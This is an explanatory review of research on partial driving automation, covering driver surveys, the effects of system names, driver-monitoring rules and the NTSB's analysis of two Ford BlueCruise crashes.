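For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 American owners between January and November 2021, with funding from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The sample included about 200 regular users of each of three systems: Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, while the other two required drivers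 to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Share of users who | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Ate at least sometimes (system on / off) | 65% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 46% / 31% |
| Texted at least sometimes (on / off) | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Looked away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes (on / off) | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
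| Watched videos at least sometimes (on / off) | 5% / 4% | 9% / 4% | 20% / 8% |
| Had received an alert about their eyes or hands | 90% | 62% | 84% |
| Reported a lockout | 44% | No such feature | 39% |
| Had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

The 53% and 42% in the first row are worrying, but the survey asked whether drivers had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself, not whether they had done so. Most of the drivers who said yes were thinking of easy conditions. Among these Super Cruise users, 95% named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways and 22% named slow local roads. Autopilot users were less selective, and 43% of those who said yes included local roads, which is about 18% of all Autopilot users surveyed.

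Super Cruise and Autopilot lock out drivers who fail to respond to alerts, but some users misunderstood the question about lockouts. Twenty described other events, such as the system switching off in bad weather or when they turned the wheel. Without those answers, the share of users who reported a lockout falls to about 40% for Super Cruise and 32% for Autopilot. The true shares may be lower still, because about a third of the drivers who reported a lockout did not know why it happened.

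Nearly half of the Autopilot users, and about a quarter of the others, had needed to brake, steer or accelerate suddenly because the car did something unexpected. When they recalled the latest occasion, only 9% to 16% said they had been doing something that took their eyes off the road, while 30% to 53% said they had been having a conversation. A scheme that counts every secondary task as misuse, as Kim and colleagues' does, would therefore include many of these drivers even though, by their own account, they had been looking ahead.

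The survey excluded owners who never or almost never used their system, so it describes people who like the technology enough to keep using it. Their answers were not always consistent. For example, 38% of Super Cruise users said they brushed their hair or did other grooming at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 9% with it off. Those answers imply that at least 29% did it more often with the system on, but only 11% said so when asked directly.

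### Watching the road and feeling safe

Drivers gave a more reassuring account in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a questionnaire study by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021). Of the about 640 people who answered its questions on partial automation, 88% agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time, and only 22% agreed that they engaged in other activities. Seven admitted to sleeping at least occasionally while using the automation.

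The method probably encouraged careful answers. The researchers recruited people at Tesla charging stations, in Tesla clubs and car forums, and among Toyota's European staff. The questionnaire began by telling them that they had to keep their eyes on the road, and Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have said what seemed socially acceptable. Even so, 79% said they always monitored the road when driving manually, compared with 62% with automation on. Respondents also reported more texting and eating with automation on. Both surveys therefore suggest that drivers pay less attention when using these systems. The surveys also conflict less than their headline figures suggest, since someone who watches the road most of the time may still text occasionally.

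In June 2020, Le Page and colleagues asked 1,018 American vehicle owners how often driver assistance had compromised their safety. Of those who had parking assist, 41% felt that it compromised their safety most or all of the time when it was on. The figure was 37% for lane keeping, 30% for adaptive cruise control and 17% for ordinary cruise control, again among people who had each feature. The paper's abstract says that at least 40% of drivers feel this way about driver assistance, but this is true only of parking assist.

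Even these figures are probably too high. The possible answers were "never", "rarely", "most of the time" and "every time", so a driver who sometimes felt unsafe had no suitable option. The survey also did not describe the features, and 36% of respondents did not know whether their car had adaptive cruise control. Of the people with lane keeping, 71% used it on most or all drives, which would be odd if more than a third felt that it usually endangered them. The comparison between features is more useful because they all had the same answer options. Nearly twice as many drivers felt unsafe with adaptive cruise control as with ordinary cruise control.

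### How drivers learn the systems

Le Page and colleagues also asked how people had learned about the systems in their cars. Respondents could give several answers, and the most common were trying the features out (38%), reading the manual (37%) and learning at the dealership (28%). Only 8% had taken a driving course. A third said a dealer had given them some training, and nearly half of those said it had lasted less than 10 minutes.

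The Department for Transport's 2026 review found that drivers generally trust partial automation but often misjudge what it can do. It cites Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than 700 people in China, in which only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla owners knew no more than other people. In a Canadian survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, drivers who believed they understood the systems trusted them more, but drivers' scores on a knowledge test were unrelated to trust.

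Some drivers are also confused about who is in control. Novakazi and colleagues studied a car with one mode that needed supervision and another that did not, and only 10% of participants understood both the modes and their responsibilities in each. In other studies in the review, drivers thought the automation was still on after it had switched off, sometimes because they had nudged the wheel or bumped a control. The same mistake, which a driver could make while looking straight ahead, apparently caused the Tesla crashes that followed an inadvertent steering override.

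Training, which the review recommends improving, can raise drivers' confidence without making them more alert. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 people with no experience of partial automation to use Super Cruise. Each received a printed guide, a video or an in-person demonstration, and then drove about 31 miles on a highway. People who had the demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals the most and were the least likely to take the wheel within 4 seconds when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

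Drivers may also forget a system's limits if they never encounter them. Singer and Jenness cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people learned about adaptive cruise control and then made ten drives over two months. The participants tended to forget the limits they had not experienced.

Experience with the system on the road does not reliably correct such errors. Walker and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, found that drivers trusted partial automation less after using it, even in situations they had not encountered. Singer and Jenness found that drivers' confidence rose after a drive, including for situations the car could not handle. The difference may depend on whether the system makes visible mistakes during the drive.

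Only one of the studies in the review came from the UK. The review is less reliable on the causes of near-crashes. It states that misuse accounted for nearly 60% of safety-critical events, citing Kim and colleagues, but their figure shows only how often misuse was present when assistance was on.

### Names, marketing and buyers

*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Researchers need to compare these names with others to tell whether the names caused that expectation.

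Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked 2,005 drivers in a national telephone survey which behaviours they thought would be safe while using a driver assistance system. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random. The name "Autopilot" made drivers most likely to consider each behaviour safe. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and the two other names.

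Because Teoh assigned the names at random, differences between buyers cannot explain this result. But few respondents had driven a car with partial automation, so the survey mainly shows what people who don't use it expect. The interviewers did not mention brands, but many people had probably heard of Autopilot from news about Tesla. The effect could therefore come from the product's reputation as well as its name.

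Singer and Jenness avoided that problem by inventing two names for Super Cruise and hiding the car's logos. Half of their participants learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities, and half about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same safety information. The AutonoDrive group was more willing to eat or talk on the phone with the system on. Even after the drive, 44% of this group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

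The effect on behaviour was smaller. The AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group, but this was not misuse because the system was hands-free. More of the AutonoDrive group took over 5 seconds to retake the wheel (23%, compared with 6%), but the difference was not statistically significant at the 4-second threshold chosen in advance (p = 0.22). The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the name.

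The benefit of the cautious materials partly faded during the drive. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group on all eight questions about whether the car would avoid a collision. Afterwards, the groups differed on only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

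The differences between owners are harder to attribute to names or advertising. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that marketing and system design likely contributed, and cites Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. Mueller and colleagues are more cautious and write that their data cannot separate the effects of system design from differences between drivers. The name alone does not explain the differences well. "Autopilot" had a stronger effect than "Super Cruise" in Teoh's survey, but Super Cruise users were more likely than Autopilot users to feel comfortable not watching the road.

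The alternative explanation is that different people buy different brands. About 70% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, compared with 52% of the ProPILOT users. Age also differed, but it does not fit the pattern well. Super Cruise users were the oldest group, with 61% aged 55 or over, but they were the most likely to report texting with the system on.

The answers about manual driving are a better test of whether Super Cruise buyers were simply more willing to take risks, because such drivers should also report more distraction with the system off. The share who reported texting was 30 percentage points higher than among ProPILOT users with the systems on, but only 4 points higher with them off. Almost equal shares of the three groups reported eating with the systems off. This suggests that something about the systems, or what owners believe about them, matters more than a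 general willingness to take risks.

Buyers could still differ in a way that does not show up when they drive manually. Some may pay for Super Cruise because they want to eat or use a phone on long trips. Its hands-free design also makes those tasks easier, regardless of how it is advertised. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign systems to drivers at random and record what they do.

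### Where drivers' accounts match the video

In both surveys and in-car video, experienced owners do other tasks more often with partial automation on, but the increase looks much larger in surveys. More than three times as many Super Cruise users reported texting at least sometimes with the system on as with it off. Among the owners whom Dunn and colleagues filmed, the odds of a visual or manual task less than doubled with the system on. Because the survey counts people and the video samples moments of driving, a driver who texts on a few trips a year could count fully in the survey but would rarely be seen texting in the video samples.

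Drivers who say they mostly watch the road may also be telling the truth. The Department for Transport cites a study by Shutko and colleagues in which Tesla owners had their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. But drivers are unlikely to know how long each glance away from the road lasts, so they may not notice long glances like those Dunn and colleagues recorded.

The accounts seem to differ more on hands-free driving. In a survey by Mueller and colleagues, only 40% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes took both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds. Morando and colleagues observed Tesla drivers on the road and, according to the Department for Transport, found that they drove hands-free from the moment they switched Autopilot on. Drivers may understate this habit or not notice it.

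Surveys can reveal mistaken beliefs that video doesn't show. After training, 88 of Singer and Jenness's 90 participants knew they had to pay attention to the road at all times, but many still thought the system would respond to vehicles beside the car. Such a belief could make an attentive driver slow to brake for the cut-ins that were common in the Virginia study.

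## Driver monitoring and what it detects

A car's sensors measure what the driver's hands, head and eyes are doing, and its software infers attention from that. The car cannot detect that its driver wrongly expects it to brake for a merging vehicle. Mueller and colleagues note that no system on sale can determine what a driver is thinking.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The simpler method is to measure turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, the sensor detected a driver's hand only if the hand moved the wheel. Some other cars have touch-sensitive wheels that detect contact without movement.

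Torque sensing may trigger an alert for a driver who is watching the road but gripping the wheel lightly. It may also miss a driver who is reading a phone in one hand while the other pulls on the wheel. US regulators had detailed data on 11 Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, and in all 11 the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

The method can also be slow. In hands-on mode, Ford's BlueCruise gives its first alert about the wheel after 15 seconds without steering input. A car at 75 mph covers about 1,650 feet in that time, and the stopped Honda in the San Antonio crash was visible from only 1,300 feet away.

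The other method uses a camera. Ford mounts it on the steering column, facing the driver, and uses it in both hands-on and hands-free modes. Software estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the centre screen, a side window or a footwell. Only looking through the windscreen counts as attentive, so a long look out of a side window counts as distraction even if the driver is checking for traffic.

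Driver monitoring cameras differ in which movements they can track. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns with the eyes, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move while the head faces forward. A system that tracks only the head would miss a lizard glance at the centre screen.

When either kind of system infers that the driver has stopped paying attention, it issues alerts that become harder to ignore. The table compares the Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study with the 2022 Ford Mach-E that the NTSB examined.

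| Stage | Tesla Model 3, wheel torque | Ford Mach-E, camera |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | An icon, a text message and a flashing blue light, with no sound | A message and a chime after 5 seconds of looking away |
| Escalation | A red icon and faster flashing, with one tone and then two | A continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel |
| Last resort | A continuous tone; the car slows and locks the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the drive | The car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

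If the Ford driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first alert is only a message on that panel, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. The Tesla sometimes skips alert stages.

According to Mueller and colleagues, designers often start with gentle alerts to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking. The last stage slows the car and imposes a lockout. Slowing the car makes a collision less severe if the driver is incapacitated, and both measures put pressure on drivers who simply ignore alerts.

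### The San Antonio glances under three rules

In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His eyes were off the road for 4 of the 5 seconds, yet the driver monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

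Ford's rule triggers an alert only when the driver looks away for 5 seconds without interruption. A look ahead of 0.2 seconds restarts the count, and the rule sets no limit on the total time a driver spends looking away.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has two rules for identifying distracted drivers. The first counts a single look away from the road as a long distraction once it lasts a set time, which the carmaker chooses between 3 and 4 seconds. The second adds up shorter glances and counts the driver as distracted when they total 10 seconds within any 30-second period. According to the NTSB, under the October 2025 version of the rules the driver had to look ahead for 2 seconds to reset this total. The table applies each rule to the San Antonio crash.

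| Rule | Last 5 seconds | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: 5 seconds continuously off the road | No alert | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact |
| Euro NCAP: 3 seconds continuously off the road | Probably no alert | The second alert would have come 2 to 5 seconds sooner |
| Euro NCAP: 10 seconds off the road within 30 | No alert from these glances alone | An alert between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, unless he had looked ahead for 2 seconds |

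The result for the 3-second rule is only probable, because the recording starts partway through a glance. The driver may have been looking away for longer than the 1.4 seconds recorded. If the glance began at least 1.6 seconds before the recording started, it would have triggered an alert under the 3-second rule but not under Ford's.

Applying the cumulative rule requires knowing how long he looked away before the recording began. The NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit of 10. It added the final 4 seconds to the two earlier glances that had triggered Ford's alerts, each lasting at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds.

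The estimate is somewhat too high because the first of those glances triggered its alert 29 seconds before the crash, so almost all of it came before the 30-second period. The glances within the period total about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any that went unrecorded. The conclusion still holds, because the two long glances fell within a single 30-second stretch and together lasted 10 to 16 seconds, which was enough to trigger an alert even without the final 4 seconds.

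The data do not show whether he looked ahead for 2 seconds, which would have reset the total, either between the alerts or after the second one. If he did so after the second alert, the final glances would not have triggered another. Otherwise, his 0.4-second glances would have left the total intact, and the system would still have classed him as distracted as he approached the Honda.

The cumulative rule is therefore the most likely of the three to have detected his distraction in the final seconds. It is less certain that another alert would have prevented the crash, because Ford's second alert came when the car was still nearly 900 feet from the Honda, far enough for an attentive driver to change lanes.

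The driver responded to alerts. Earlier in the trip, he had twice been alerted to hold the wheel, and each time he did so within 2 seconds. Both alerts about his gaze also stopped before escalating, so he must have looked back at the road. But Ford's system accepted a look too short for him to recognise a stopped car.

Laboratory studies that the NTSB cites explain why such looks are too short. When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, people could usually spot it within a quarter to half a second. When only 1% of the scenes did, people given a brief view missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. Hazards are similarly rare for a driver on a nearly empty motorway at night. These results support requiring a longer look before the count resets, but do not establish that 2 seconds is the right length.

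The current rules may be weaker on this point. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has testers use whatever reset time the carmaker declares. The accompanying protocol requires only that the look be long enough for the driver to interpret the road situation fully.

### A phone in the line of sight

These timing rules don't help if the monitoring system registers a driver who is looking at a phone as looking at the road. This may have happened in Philadelphia, where the driver was apparently holding a phone on top of the steering wheel.

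NTSB investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E by matching the seat, steering column and posture. They then asked a test driver to look at markers on the windscreen, markers just below it and a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The system correctly classified looks just below the windscreen as off the road, but whenever the driver looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, it classified his gaze as on the road.

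The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it does not capture the area between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A driver looking at a phone there has almost the same head and eye position as one looking at traffic. The test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have read her phone without triggering an alert, but it does not prove that she did.

A system could look for the phone itself instead of relying on gaze. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera had photographed part of the apparent phone and the driver's thumb around it, so the image contained some of the information needed. Euro NCAP now gives points for detecting phones in several positions, including the upper left and upper right of the steering wheel. It excludes phones held in the central part of the driver's view through the windscreen, so a car could earn full marks for phone detection and still miss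 a phone held there.

### Requirements and ratings

The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. According to the NTSB, the systems must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation.

Euro NCAP's requirements are voluntary, but carmakers need to meet them to get the best ratings. Driver monitoring is worth 25 points in the 2026 scheme, up from two, according to Auto Express. Fifteen points are for detecting distraction and phone use, and ten are for detecting impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness.

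Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades partial automation separately. It caps a car's score for assisting the driver at its score for keeping the driver engaged, so better steering cannot make up for weak monitoring. Systems that detect hands on the wheel only through steering torque get no points for that check. Cars can earn a bonus for locking drivers out of the assistance after three distractions within 30 minutes.

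The grading also covers marketing. A name with a word such as "assist" gets 10 points, a neutral name gets five and a name with "auto" or "pilot" gets none. This fits the survey evidence that the name "Autopilot" makes people more willing to let go of the wheel.

In the United States, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rates the Lexus LS's Teammate acceptable, the GMC Sierra's system and one version of the Nissan Ariya's marginal, and the other 11 poor. The table lists four of the areas tested.

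| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera or face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, holding an object | None |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third kind, or slowing, within 20 | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency procedures | Slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out | GM Super Cruise |
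| Other safety features | Work only with seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

IIHS rated both Ford systems, including BlueCruise, poor overall, although they met all the requirements for attention reminders and nearly all those for driver monitoring. The test car was a Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The Ford systems did not detect when the test driver was holding a phone-sized foam block, which was one of the weaknesses that the NTSB later investigated.

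The reminder test would have been less likely to reveal the problem in San Antonio. A car passes the test if it responds to a driver who keeps looking away, but the San Antonio driver kept glancing back.

These ratings are also getting old. The Tesla software that IIHS tested predates the December 2023 recall, and carmakers can change alert timing with a software update. IIHS noted that every category had at least one system that performed well, so carmakers could fix many of the weaknesses with existing technology.

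The US has no federal standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE and then make it mandatory. According to NHTSA, SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented initial results in November 2025.

In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its earlier requests with a broader one, asking NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and issues alerts early enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away. It made a similar recommendation to Ford for its new cars.

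### Effects on behaviour and crashes

Some evidence suggests that monitoring changes what drivers do. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers who received reminders looked ahead far more than those who did not, although their instructions also differed and 28% still hit the obstacle.

Mueller and colleagues provide the best evidence from ordinary driving. The 14 Tesla drivers they studied had 16 lockouts in a month, about one for every 760 miles on Autopilot, and lockouts became less common over time. The researchers conclude that robust safeguards can lead to safer behaviour.

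That conclusion is only partly justified, because the same drivers looked away from the road more as they learned when the reminders came. Drivers might adapt to a camera in the same way, by glancing at the road briefly to satisfy the system. All 14 drivers had the same safeguards, so the study cannot show whether stricter ones would have worked better.

Comparisons between systems have not established whether more prominent warnings reduce the time drivers spend on secondary tasks. In the study by Reagan and colleagues, the Volvo drivers with the most prominent warnings spent the most time on such tasks, but their steering assistance and training also differed from the other drivers'.

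Evidence on whether driver monitoring reduces crashes is even weaker. IIHS rates how systems respond to a test driver and uses no crash data, so its ratings cannot show that drivers of better-rated cars crash less. A carmaker can change the alerts on thousands of cars at once with a software update, and researchers could compare crashes per mile before and after the change. However, they would need mileage by type of road, which carmakers seldom publish.

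### Nuisance alerts, privacy and wandering minds

Stricter rules produce more alerts, and some will go to drivers who are paying attention. A driver who gets a warning for checking a mirror may learn to ignore later ones or turn the system off.

Euro NCAP has tried to limit this problem. It awards points for warnings only when they respond to glances unrelated to driving, such as at the centre screen or a passenger. When a driver looks at a mirror or the instrument panel for too long, the car can earn points without an alert by making its emergency braking or lane support more sensitive. Testers also note irrelevant warnings during drives on public roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold points if a system has serious problems with driver acceptance.

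Some of Euro NCAP's other concessions are harder to justify. With partial automation on, carmakers can extend the 3-second limit for long glances to 4.5 seconds, only half a second less than Ford's limit in the San Antonio crash. They must keep the 3-second limit in at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic. The longer limit reduces unnecessary alerts on an empty road, but the San Antonio driver was on a quiet motorway and would probably have got it too.

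Annoyance may also be less of an obstacle than carmakers fear. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which many regular users of partial automation found attention reminders only mildly annoying. They disliked lockouts and other emergency measures much more, which is probably why those measures work.

A camera aimed at the driver's face also raises privacy questions. According to the NTSB, Ford's system saves a photograph of the driver from 2 seconds before a crash. One of Ford's data programmes also transmits changes in gaze and alert status from a random selection of cars. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep using it. Ford removes identifying details for its own analysis, but it can link records to a particular car for an investigation.

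A car can check the driver's gaze and discard the images immediately, so monitoring does not require storing them. Without stored data, however, investigators could not have measured how long the San Antonio driver looked away. He told Ford that he was paying attention but might have glanced at the navigation screen. The NTSB wants federal rules to require cars to record alerts and monitoring faults. Such a record would reveal less about the driver than a photograph, but it would also give investigators less evidence about a crash like the one in Philadelphia, where the photograph showed the phone.

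The most basic limitation of driver monitoring is that open eyes are weak evidence of attention, because drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds wander. A gaze alert would not have helped most of the drivers who hit the obstacle in the Volvo experiment.

Ford's camera system was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Its separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering manually. The Philadelphia driver, whose blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, could therefore appear attentive to the camera as long as she faced forward. Euro NCAP now gives points to systems that detect impairment, eye closures of 1 to 2 seconds, and sleep, though closed eyes are much easier to define and test than impaired judgement.

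Some drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring, and IIHS tests how well systems resist this.

### Limiting roads and speeds, and detecting more hazards

If monitoring cannot guarantee attention, carmakers can restrict the system to places where inattention is less dangerous. Ford restricts hands-free driving with BlueCruise to mapped highways, which the NTSB considers safer than relying on drivers to follow the manual. But BlueCruise's hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

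The benefit of such restrictions depends on how many crashes happen on unsuitable roads. In NHTSA's analysis of 106 Autopilot crashes, about a quarter mainly involved use in conditions that the manual warned about. These included rain, snow and ice, which a map of approved roads does not exclude. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes and all 16 emergency-scene crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where map-based limits would normally allow the system.

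Maps can also be too coarse. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone on an approved road. BlueCruise stays on in a work zone unless the lanes close or become too narrow, and it does not monitor the driver more strictly there. The NTSB suggests that systems could respond to more complex conditions with lower speeds or earlier alerts.

Limiting speed can achieve some of the same effect as stricter alerts. At 75 mph, a driver who looks away for 5 seconds travels 550 feet without seeing the road. Shortening the allowed glance to 3 seconds reduces that distance to 330 feet, as does keeping the 5-second allowance and slowing to 45 mph. Slowing down also gives the driver and the sensors more time to respond.

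Ford's speed restriction is weak by comparison. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car changes to hands-on mode, in which BlueCruise can operate at up to 113 mph. The NTSB notes that this speed is far beyond what current emergency braking can handle. Lower limits on BlueCruise's speed would have made little difference in San Antonio unless they were well below the speed of other traffic, because the car was travelling only about 5 mph over the posted limit. Driving that much slower than other traffic could also be hazardous.

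Better hazard detection would help even when a driver does not respond at all. IIHS reports that over 77% of the 2026 models it had tested earned an acceptable or good rating for preventing front-to-rear crashes, compared with just over 70% of 2025 models. The test uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as well as a car.

Carmakers can also use driver monitoring to make collision warnings and emergency braking respond earlier. For full marks, Euro NCAP requires the forward collision warning or emergency braking to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. The more sensitive setting must take effect within 1 second of the driver looking away, so even the glances in San Antonio would have been long enough to activate it. At 75 mph, a car travels about 22 feet in 0.2 seconds, but the earlier response is possible only if the sensors have detected the hazard. In Philadelphia,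 the car detected the stopped vehicle far too late for this to help.

A driver will have fewer reasons to doubt a car that detects more hazards. Bainbridge's argument about automation implies that the driver will then supervise the car less closely and be less prepared for the hazards it still misses. Better detection could still prevent more crashes than this complacency causes, but the benefit would be smaller than a test with an attentive driver suggests.
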